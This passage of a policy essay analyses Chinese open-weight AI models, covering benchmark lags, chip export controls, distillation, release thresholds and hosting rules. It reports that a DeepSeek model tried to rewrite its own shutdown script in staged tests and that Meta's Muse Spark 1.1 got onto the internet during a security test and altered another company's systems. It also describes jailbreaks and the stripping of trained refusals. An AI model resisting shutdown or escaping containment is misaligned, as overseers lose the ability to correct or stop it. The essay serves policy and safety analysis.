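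The PortBench row is probably the most informative, because CAISI built the test and keeps it private, so no developer could have trained on it. GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as the two best models. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on this test CAISI found it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

The same pattern had already appeared in November 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93 to 92, but scored below GPT-5 and the older Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks that require many steps.

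One explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects this of Kimi K3 because the model is brittle. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he is not a neutral judge of Moonshot, but CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 also suggests such tuning. If he is right, public benchmarks understate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

Z.ai did better on the newest test outside cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, behind Claude Fable 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. GLM-5.2 was fifth. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, two months before GLM-5.3 came out. The test ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, so American software may account for some of the score.

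### What a lag of a few months amounts to

The same lag in months matters more when models are improving quickly. If ability doubles every D months, a lag of L months means the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

The best available value for D is 4.7 months, from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The measure is the length of hacking task, in the time a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time when limited to 2.5 million tokens. For Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length for leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

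With D at 4.7 months, a lag of 4 months gives a factor of 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, and a lag of 7 months gives about 2.8. So if an open model could reliably handle 16-minute tasks, the leading closed model could handle tasks of roughly 29 to 45 minutes. The older lag of 6 to 10 months gives factors of 2.4 to 4.4.

The choice of D makes a big difference:

| Doubling time | Lag of 4 to 7 months | Lag of 6 to 10 months |
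|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | 2.0 to 3.3 times | 2.8 to 5.4 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times | 2.4 to 4.4 times |
| 5.7 months | 1.6 to 2.3 times | 2.1 to 3.4 times |
| 8 months | 1.4 to 1.8 times | 1.7 to 2.4 times |

The 5.7-month figure comes from the research firm Lyptus. The Decoder describes its work in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus tested against ten professional security experts and used a 50 percent success rate, so it measured something slightly different. UK AISI itself estimated eight months in November 2025, before newer models made that look too slow.

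The doubling time may now be even shorter than 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend by a wide margin, but the institute doesn't know whether they began a faster one. It can't find out with its current tasks, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones every time. If progress has sped up, open models could trail by fewer months without getting any closer in ability. With a doubling time of three months, for example, a lag of 4 to 7 months would mean a gap of a factor of 2.5 to 5, slightly more than the old lag meant at the old speed.

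The factors also don't measure danger. A model that handles tasks twice as long isn't twice as harmful, and a hospital with unpatched software may be just as exposed to the weaker model. The danger also depends on price. At the developers' advertised rates, UK AISI put the cost of a full run on the simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although each would be less likely to succeed.

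### Where the computing power came from

Chinese developers may have narrowed the lag by using chips more efficiently, obtaining more of them legally or illegally, renting them abroad, or distilling American models. Stricter enforcement is the remedy if most of the progress came from smuggled chips, but it would achieve much less if the progress came from better methods.

GLM-5.3 is an example of progress without a new base model. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai started from the same base as GLM-5.2 and trained it further in longer and more varied task environments. The two models launched only two months apart, and Japan's institute found that the ability to develop attack code had more than doubled. The stage of training that used the most computing power was presumably already over, so a chip shortage would have slowed this work less. But the extra training also needs chips,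 since the model has to attempt long tasks repeatedly, and nobody outside Z.ai seems to know how many hours it took.

DeepSeek V3, the most famous example of efficiency, shows what a good team could do with chips that the original export controls allowed. It is often misread as proof that the controls don't work. Its training cost of $5.6 million assumed about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the first American rule, and the chip stayed legal to export until the United States tightened the rule in October 2023.

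Legal sales since then can't explain the Chinese models released in the summer of 2026. The first licensed H200s reached China only in August, after GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had launched and too late to contribute much to GLM-5.3. They are more likely to affect later models, and the effect could be large. At an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in a single quarter would be 80,000 chips. If all of them trained one model at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, in about five weeks. No company would have all of them, but the results of a policy that allows sales on this scale don't show what strict denial would do.

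That leaves older stocks, Chinese-made chips, rented computing and smuggling. The Decoder reports that the advanced chips Kratsios accused Moonshot of using were Nvidia's GB300s. If he is right, Kimi K3 is evidence that companies can evade the controls, and perhaps also that the chips are worth the effort of evading them.

The threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented computing is low compared with what training a frontier model requires, but it still allows substantial training. An H200 and an H800 do roughly the same amount of arithmetic per hour, so a data centre just under the threshold, with about 750 H200s, could repeat V3's final training run in about five months. A company might also spread its work across several data centres, although training one model over long distances is slow and awkward.

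Distillation probably helped too, but the hacking tests are weak evidence of how much. The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so anyone who copied Claude's answers would collect plenty of good code but very few exploits.

This explanation may be wrong, because a model trained without any of Claude's output could show the same gap if Moonshot had spent little effort on security tasks. GLM-5.3 also weakens the case for it. Z.ai says that its model gained hacking ability from further training in task environments, and it did so within weeks of Kimi K3's poor result. Blocking the distillation of hacking skills would therefore, at most, slow a developer that had no other way to teach them.

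### Do scarce chips encourage open release?

Chip scarcity reduces the sales that Chinese start-ups lose by publishing their weights, because they couldn't have served all those customers anyway. But they still need a positive reason to publish, such as attracting engineers, investors or foreign customers who don't trust a Chinese server. Critics of the controls who say that scarcity pushes start-ups to publish overlook the need for such a reason. A company that can't meet demand for its product doesn't usually give the design away. It could instead raise its prices, limit each customer's use or charge cloud companies for a licence.

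Some facts fit this weaker version. ByteDance, which probably has more computing power than any other Chinese AI company, keeps its main Doubao models closed. Alibaba publishes the weights of most Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are smaller and presumably shorter of computing power, publish the weights of their best models.

The timing fits less well with the idea that the chip controls pushed Chinese companies to open their models. The controls began in October 2022, yet Baidu and others opened their models only after DeepSeek R1 became famous in January 2025. They seem to have been copying DeepSeek's success rather than reacting to a new chip shortage. Meta had also published the weights of its Llama models, even though it could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted.

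Publishing doesn't reliably bring in other hosts either. CAISI found that Hugging Face users downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking only a tenth as often in its first month as they had R1. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model, on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha before it published the weights. The model attracted many users there. Offering it that way would be an odd strategy for a company with no chips to spare, unless other firms were supplying the servers.

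Chip scarcity therefore plausibly contributed to the start-ups' decisions to release open weights, but it is a poor explanation for the open-weight movement as a whole. A fair test would be whether a company's release policy changes when its chip supply does. If Moonshot or Z.ai got plenty of chips and then began to keep its best models closed, the critics would have a strong case, although prestige, investors and government pressure might also have changed in the meantime.

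### What would have happened without the controls

Some of the lag would exist without the controls, because American companies started earlier, have more money and keep their best work secret, so its length doesn't measure what the controls achieved. Suppose the present lag is six months. If it would have been two months with free trade in chips, the controls bought four months, and if it would have been six, they bought none. It could even have been longer than six, if the shortage forced Chinese engineers to find methods they would otherwise have ignored. All three cases fit the published test results equally well, including the recent narrowing of the lag, which distillation or the open publication of good methods could have caused despite the controls.

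Comparisons with other countries help only a little, because no country is similar enough to China to show what it would have done without the controls. The French company Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, and it publishes many of its models, yet the strongest open models have still come from China. Access to chips is evidently not enough to produce the strongest open models. This doesn't show that chips are unimportant, since Mistral also has less money and fewer engineers than Alibaba.

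Release dates are also an imperfect measure of the American lead. American companies hold some models back for months, so their internal lead may be longer than the gap between public releases, but Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

Better data would narrow the possibilities. The most useful data would show how many operations it took to train each major Chinese model, including failed runs, and which chips performed them. Investigators would also need to know where those chips were, whether the developer bought or rented them, and what it would have bought if the law had allowed. If they also knew when American laboratories finished comparable models, they could estimate how much a shortage of chips delayed each Chinese model.

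Companies have little reason to publish any of this, particularly if some of the chips were illegal. Z.ai may be the easiest company to start with. CAISI notes that it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had revenue of $105 million in 2025. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, which should show spending on computing in some form, even if they don't name the chips.

In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, and the rule on rented computing took effect within the same month. If both restrictions hold and chips still limit Chinese developers, their open models should fall further behind by mid-2027. This might have provided a natural experiment, but Anthropic's recent measures against distillation could have the same effect. If the lag grows, both defenders of chip controls and those who blame distillation could cite it as evidence.

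## What can governments still do about a model anyone can download?

Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, but governments can still influence what the next open-weight model can do and how well prepared its likely victims are. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews 11 techniques, none of which offers a hard guarantee. The institute's researchers think the two most important are leaving dangerous material out of the training data and running audits in which testers can alter the model as well as question it.

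Both measures come before release, and the developer decides whether to take them. This is a problem for Washington because the developers that matter most are in Beijing and Hangzhou. The measures that don't need Chinese consent mostly come after release and limit the damage.

| Measure | When | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an altered copy of the model | Before release | The developer's |
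| Common thresholds for release | Before release | The developers', and the Chinese government's if the thresholds are to be binding |
| Filtering training data, tamper-resistant safeguards | Before release | The developer's |
| Staged access and licence terms | At release | The developer's |
| Rules for hosting companies | After release | Nobody's in China, except for hosts there |
| Warnings and software repairs | After release | Nobody's in China |
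| Shared incident reports | After release | Both governments', for incidents inside China |

### Testing the version an attacker would have

The developer of a closed-weight model can test the product its customers will use, including the filters. Testing an open-weight model this way tells us little, because an attacker will run it without the filters and will probably retrain it to stop refusing. A good tester therefore imitates the attacker by switching off everything that runs on the developer's servers and fine-tuning the model to be as harmful as possible, and then measures what it can do. UK AISI considers this fine-tuning crucial for open-weight releases.

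OpenAI ran such a test in 2025. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, the company delayed gpt-oss, trained it to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have since appeared, much as OpenAI assumed in its test. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a process like OpenAI's for Inkling, in which four outside organisations got early access and looked for risks including biological, cyber and sabotage risks.

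Outside tests of Chinese models have mostly found weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although the company, then called Zhipu AI, had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one.

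Kimi K3 did little better. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot then published the weights anyway (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*).

The Kimi K3 result can't be used to compare the two countries' safeguards, because the institutes had deliberately switched off the American models' filters. Closed American models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web also reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of all-purpose jailbreaks for two of them, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though those companies can at least patch them. Refusing more requests isn't always better, since Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in because Claude refused to help. But defenders rarely need help with dangerous biology, and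 it is hard to see whom GLM-5.2's willingness to provide it was meant to serve.

DeepSeek has recently been more careful. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but could not review or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of cases without DeepSeek's server filters and in 12 percent with them. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, but that the model could still disable software intended to shut it down.

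These rates come from staged tests, so they are a poor guide to how often a model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. The drop from 40 to 12 percent is more informative, because the filters that caused it stay on DeepSeek's servers when somebody downloads the weights.

Foreign testers can do some of this work before the weights are released, without an invitation. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes finished their first assessment in between. They couldn't alter the model, and Moonshot had no obligation to act on their findings. Still, asking Chinese developers to wait for outside testers to report seems more realistic than asking them not to publish, since the delay would be a few weeks at most.

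### Thresholds that move

Test results are of little use unless somebody has decided in advance what result would stop a release. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on this. It will approve a model for its own website and for download separately. In each of four areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) it will compare the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed ones:

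- L1: The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- L2: The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. Publication requires an analysis of the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk and approval by an ethics committee.
- L3: The model matches or beats the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek then needs documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

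This is an improvement on publishing first and saying nothing. Grading each area separately makes sense because a model with mediocre average scores could still be unusually good at biology.

The weak spot is DeepSeek's testing. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists three questions that DeepSeek will ask: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. The second answer is of little use for a downloadable model, because a user can change what the model tends to do by fine-tuning it. DeepSeek will run its tests without server filters on every model it plans to publish. But as the Chinese press describes the test, it leaves in place the refusals trained into the weights, so it falls short of the worst-case test that UK AISI recommends.

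The thresholds also move whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. Suppose DeepSeek had a model that scored 40 percent on ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test. At the start of August, the strongest open-weight model on that test was Kimi K3, with 32 percent in Z.ai's figures, so DeepSeek's model would have been L2 and needed the committee's approval. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which scored 54 percent, so DeepSeek's model would have dropped to L1.

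A model's level also depends on which test is used. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54 on ExploitBench, compared with 78 for Claude Mythos 5. That result would make GLM-5.3 L2. But it narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws more than exploiting them, and that result would make it L3.

DeepSeek could reply that a weaker model adds little danger when criminals can already download a stronger one. OpenAI and Thinking Machines justified their own releases in much the same way. Each decision may be right on its own, but together they let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's approach for this reason, calling it "a moving target".

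The red lines could stop this drift, because they describe outcomes and don't depend on other companies' models. DeepSeek draws on the categories in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models. The committee has at least seven members, from teams that include safety and legal as well as product and operations, and it invites outside experts when it sees a need. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) doubts whether voluntary promises of this kind will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

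DeepSeek promises that the staff who evaluate a model will be independent of those who manage its release, and that each future model's documentation will state which risks the company assessed and why it decided to publish. If a foreign tester then finds a serious danger that the documentation left out, outsiders can ask DeepSeek to explain that omission.

Two governments could agree on a fixed threshold, defined as a score on a named test, that would not change when a competitor released a new model. It would need Beijing's support to bind Moonshot and Z.ai as well as DeepSeek. According to Tech Policy Press, Xi's July speech in Shanghai encouraged open source but also called for security and controllability, so such a rule would not obviously contradict official policy.

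### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still contains the information they withhold. A developer can keep such information out of the model by screening the training text and deleting documents on, for example, how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If somebody later removes the refusals, the model will respond to dangerous questions but lack the information to answer them.

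The best evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at Oxford, the nonprofit EleutherAI and UK AISI. They trained models on filtered text, then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, and filtering did not reduce their general performance. UK AISI says filtering was more than ten times as effective against such attacks as defences added after training.

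Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That slightly overstates the case. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 50,000 times as many tokens as the researchers used in their attacks, so a government weapons programme could train the filtered model for much longer than they did. A lone criminal would have more trouble, because he would first have to find 300 million tokens of good text on the subject.

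*The Open-Weight Problem*, a commentary from July 2026, calls data filtering promising but notes that researchers have tested it only at relatively small scales. Screening trillions of tokens is expensive, and the filter will miss some dangerous documents and discard some harmless ones. Even if the training data contained nothing about a virus, a user may restore some of the missing knowledge by giving the model the relevant papers.

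Filtering is also better suited to biology than to hacking. Few people need a general assistant to know how to culture a dangerous virus, but finding software flaws takes mostly the same skills as writing software. GLM-5.3 would probably have become good at hacking even if its training text had been filtered, because it learned to hack through practice. Z.ai rewarded it for finding security flaws in simulated environments, and its ability to build exploits improved more than the company had intended. The equivalent precaution would be to leave out those environments, but Z.ai added them because customers want a model that can find flaws in their code.

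Other researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove. Özcan and colleagues describe training that makes a model resist tampering, encryption that lets only authorised users modify the parameters, and "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. None of these methods is ready yet. UK AISI says that a user can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes, with a few dozen examples. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo reported that researchers there and at FAR.AI could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested (*Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'*).

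Trained-in refusals still stop casual misuse and some accidents. GLM-5.3 refused far more than GLM-5.2 had in SaferAI's evaluation, although the two tests differed. But removing GLM-5.3's refusals would cost an estimated $4,400, which isn't much of an obstacle to a ransomware gang.

Foreign governments can't force a Chinese company to filter its training data, and outsiders can't see what it removed. But once the weights are public, outsiders can check the result by fine-tuning a copy and measuring how quickly it learns the missing material. That makes filtering a better subject for an agreement than most of a developer's internal practices.

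### Eleven days

Staged access means giving a new model to a few trusted users before everyone else. Axios reported that Z.ai let selected security partners work with GLM-5.3 in controlled environments before the weights came out. The delay was supposed to last two weeks, but noze's *GLM-5.3* says that Z.ai published the weights on August 25, 11 days after the launch.

Z.ai's eleven-day delay is long enough for a software company to fix a flaw it has just learned about, but too short for every hospital using the software to install the fix. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, and have set no end date for this requirement. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview had more than four months before anything comparable was available to download. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the GLM-5.3 launch by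 warning that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His company competes with Z.ai, but the brief delay does not address his warning.

Özcan and colleagues would keep some models in a restricted tier for longer. Developers would give the weights only to credentialed researchers, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. The scheme is less safe than this comparison suggests. If a researcher misuses one set of medical records, the biobank can revoke their access and limit further harm. If one of 500 approved researchers uploads a model's weights, access to that model is no longer restricted. Özcan and colleagues also suggest a sandbox in which researchers work with a model without receiving the file. This avoids the risk of a leak by researchers, but in effect it keeps the model closed until the developer decides otherwise.

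Governments don't have to run these schemes, but they could make them more useful by telling developers which power companies, hospitals and software suppliers should get early access. A Chinese or American developer is unlikely to include utilities from the other country unless somebody asks. Anthropic, for example, excluded Chinese organisations from Mythos.

Licences are an even weaker control. DeepSeek mainly uses the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model. A developer could choose stricter terms, but criminals would ignore them. Stricter terms would work better on established companies. For instance, a licence could require any firm that hosts the model commercially to screen requests and keep logs, and the developer could sue a host that refused. But DeepSeek and Z.ai have shown no interest in giving up the permissive terms that make their models so popular.

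### Hosting companies

After a model's weights are released, a government can still regulate the companies that distribute and run the model. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment and enforcing the ban through Hugging Face, where people download models, and through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where people run them.

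The usual objection to a ban is that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so it would stop only honest users. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control. Guns are a poor comparison because they can't be copied for free. His other example, child abuse images, is much closer because they are also files. Governments haven't eliminated these images, but hosting companies remove them, police forces in many countries cooperate against them, and ordinary people don't come across them by accident.

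The size of the strongest models helps enforcement. Running Kimi K3 takes a rack of data-centre chips, which most criminals would have to rent, and a cloud company can check what its customers are running, or at least who they are. These checks stop working as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models. They also fail against people who rent chips in a country that doesn't require the checks, or who break into somebody else's servers.

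Removing a model from Hugging Face, the main download site, is useful even though copies survive. UK AISI writes that removal can slow the model's spread, and that developers can make a dangerous version obsolete by offering a safer and better one. Hugging Face would also need to find the model's derivatives, which is harder. Methods for tracing a model's ancestry exist, and UK AISI compares them to fingerprints, which are worth having even though people can evade them with some effort.

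The United States can impose such rules on American hosts without China's agreement. But Alibaba runs a similar download site, ModelScope, and Chinese clouds rent out chips to foreign customers. A model banned in both countries would be considerably harder to find than one banned only in the United States, so Beijing's agreement would add a lot here.

### Preparing for the next one

The lag between closed and downloadable models lets defenders predict what downloadable models will soon be able to do and, as AISI notes, gives them some time to prepare. Once a closed model can break into small business networks, a government can warn the owners of those networks, on the assumption that a downloadable model will be able to do the same within the year.

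Warnings don't help people who can't act on them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the AI systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He is right about hospitals, but that is a reason to spend public money on their software, regardless of who releases which models. Some of the tools are free, such as Antares, a set of open-weight models from Cisco that look for vulnerabilities in code.

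In biology, Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA to order compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and checks the customer. Screening works equally well whether someone used a Chinese model, an American one or a textbook, because they still have to obtain the DNA. They could order it from a company in a country that doesn't require screening, though, so common rules between the United States and China would be valuable even if the two countries never agreed on anything about AI.

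Shared incident reports would help defenders learn from each other's failures, but companies don't always volunteer them quickly. On August 5, Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta had put the model on sale weeks earlier. With open-weight models, the developer may never hear about an incident, because the copy runs on somebody else's machine. The report has to come from the operator or the victim, as it did when Hugging Face described the July attack. A useful report would name the model and its version, and explain what the model did and which precaution failed. Companies can share reports without a treaty, but Washington would learn of an incident inside a Chinese power grid only through the Chinese government.

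### Rules that follow capability

Several writers want release rules to depend on what a model can do, not which country it comes from. The conduct of Meta and DeepSeek supports this approach. Meta published Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, while DeepSeek has now committed to testing before release. A rule aimed only at Chinese models would have exempted Meta and restricted DeepSeek regardless of that commitment.

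Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers may release a model more openly the better they can demonstrate that it is safe. Government testing bodies such as UK AISI would set the thresholds and publish the methods. For each release, the developer would present a safety case, a structured argument that links specific safety claims to evidence. Most current models would stay open, but Özcan and colleagues accept that some future ones may be too dangerous for any open tier.

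Developers can decline to take part in this system. As the paper notes, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The system would show that the developer had not made a safety case, which might influence a bank or a ministry choosing a model but wouldn't stop criminals from downloading it. The tiers need to be backed by law, or at least by a government that the developer doesn't want to antagonize.

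The American pre-release review currently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy argues that whatever justifies reviewing closed models also justifies reviewing open ones. After the Muse Spark 1.1 incident, Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, 1.2. It would be strange to test 1.1 but exempt 1.2 because anyone can download it.

He also responds to the objection that testing is pointless when users can strip out the safeguards. He writes that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is true but not a very good answer, because the owner of a closed model can watch for both and close the accounts involved. A better answer is that the review should test the model with its safeguards removed and pass it only if it is still harmless.

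If Moonshot declined to submit its next model for review, MacCarthy would shut it out of the American market, which he thinks would also give the United States leverage in talks with China. That leverage is limited, because Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models but have never paid a Chinese developer. A ban would deprive the developers of prestige and future customers, but little present income. It would push American companies towards reviewed models and hinder careless criminals. It would barely affect a capable attacker in a third country, which is why MacCarthy wants China's help with hosts beyond the reach of American law. He and Schonander have advised against pressing Beijing to restrict releases. A market rule would still apply some of that pressure, although it would also apply to Meta.

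Hedlin proposes a policy that doesn't depend on the Chinese developer's consent. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. Federal agencies would prefer those models when they need a model they can host and customise themselves. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could sell the right to distil their best models to American open-weight developers.

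Hedlin also argues that an agreement would be easier to reach if the United States had strong open-weight models of its own. If it proposed limits on open-weight models without having any strong ones, China would suspect a trick to hold back its industry. If both countries had frontier open-weight models, they would be giving up comparable things.

If Moonshot ignores the new standards, Hedlin's plan still improves what most people use, because many companies would choose a safer American model that was as good and as cheap. It does nothing about people who want a dangerous model. They will pick the most capable one with the weakest safeguards, however few others use it. The distillation rights could even make things worse, because an open-weight model trained with Anthropic's full cooperation would probably arrive sooner than one trained on covertly collected answers, and defenders would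 lose some of the months they now have. The plan would be a net gain in safety only if the payments depended on strict tests of the altered model.

Hedlin's least demanding suggestion, sharing methods for making open-weight models safer, may be the most useful with a reluctant developer. He compares it to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. A Chinese company that would never admit an American inspector can still read *Deep Ignorance* and filter its own training data, without asking either government for permission or losing customers.

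## Will Beijing keep letting its strongest models be released?

Chinese developers may soon need a licence to publish the largest language models. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including these models, and would treat publishing one as an export. The government would approve these exports almost automatically, so open releases could continue, but it would have a legal means of stopping them.

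### What companies and the state gain

The German research institute MERICS says in *Artificial Intelligence* that many Chinese companies followed DeepSeek and Alibaba into open release because they hoped to win over researchers and developers around the world. An engineer in São Paulo has little reason to pay an unknown Beijing start-up for access to its model, but if she can download it for free, she may try it and tell her colleagues. The Chinese companies had little competition because the leading American companies had kept their models closed.

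Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, wrote in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that the attention DeepSeek received also showed other start-ups how open release could help them find investors and engineers. Rong (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that DeepSeek's latest funding round has grown to 100 billion yuan, roughly $14 billion, and that Moonshot will list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. But shareholders will want sales, and a company that is already famous gains less from its next free release; Alibaba, for instance, kept Qwen3-Max closed.

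The Chinese state gains things that no single company would pay for. Webster writes that people who build on Chinese technology may think better of China, and that Qwen's users may take more business to Chinese cloud companies. Cheap models that are nearly as good also put pressure on the prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may please leaders who want to answer the American chip controls. (The chip shortage itself makes giving a model away less costly for a start-up.)

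Chinese officials are proud of how widely people use the models. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) cites a government ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. That is nearly nine times the 1.15 billion that Lambert and Brand found on Hugging Face in March, and the newspaper doesn't explain how the ministry counted. The article also mentions Sea-Lion v4, a model for South-East Asian languages that developers in Singapore built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sea-Lion is a better sign of influence than any download total, because its developers now have a reason to care what Alibaba publishes next.

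Foreign use of Chinese models is still small compared with use in China. In the week to November 15, developers sent 119 trillion tokens through Chinese models on OpenRouter, which put China first for the 29th week running. People in China use more than 500 trillion tokens a day, so the OpenRouter total is about a thirtieth of a week's use there. OpenRouter misses most foreign use, but the comparison suggests that Chinese AI companies could survive losing their foreign users, so the government would lose influence more than income if it restricted releases.

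### Xi's speech

Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Some foreign observers concluded that he had settled the matter in favour of open weights, but Webster thinks they relied on that one line and ignored the rest of what he said.

Xi offered four views on international AI development. The first, on openness and shared benefit, included the line on open source. In the second, he called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. Near the end, he asked for better measures "to guard against loss of control".

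Webster traces the phrase praising open source to a 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have had in mind the downloadable language models it now seems to describe. The pairing of openness with control is also familiar. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires "equal emphasis" on both. Mandarin generally uses one word for "security" and "safety", so a promise of security can cover rogue AI, foreign hackers and political stability at once, and "control" is similarly broad.

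The speech therefore doesn't show whether Xi would let a company publish a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, and officials could quote it to justify either decision.

### Which dangers might change officials' minds

The Chinese government could have stopped any of the releases, by law or by other means, so Webster infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. This is reasonable, but it depends on officials having known what the models could do. The British and American institutes published their first cyber results for Kimi K3 a week after its launch, and Chinese officials may not have had better evidence.

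Webster doubts the common suggestion that Beijing will close the models once dissidents can use them. Chinese internet users have to verify their identity several times before they can reach a large audience, and the authorities watch the platforms. Developers train some political discipline into the weights, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He adds that if discontent became too widespread for the police to contain, the Communist Party would be in danger with or without AI.

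Webster is probably right, though two of these points are weaker than the others. Users can fine-tune political refusals away much like any others, and a small model on a laptop is good enough to write a leaflet. But the dissident's difficulty is distributing the leaflet, and a language model doesn't help much with that.

He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger, although they evidently hadn't been enough by August. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego made a similar prediction in July. He told Shen (2026) that as open models come close to posing the cyber and biological risks that Mythos does, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find the models too dangerous to release.

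Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 eight days after Webster's essay appeared, and Anthropic later placed the model in the same class as Mythos Preview. If Witzke's threshold depends on ability alone, Beijing either failed to notice that GLM-5.3 had crossed it or set it higher than he expected. An attack might influence Beijing more than a test score. If criminals used GLM-5.3 to shut down a Chinese bank, officials would have to explain why they had allowed anyone to download it.

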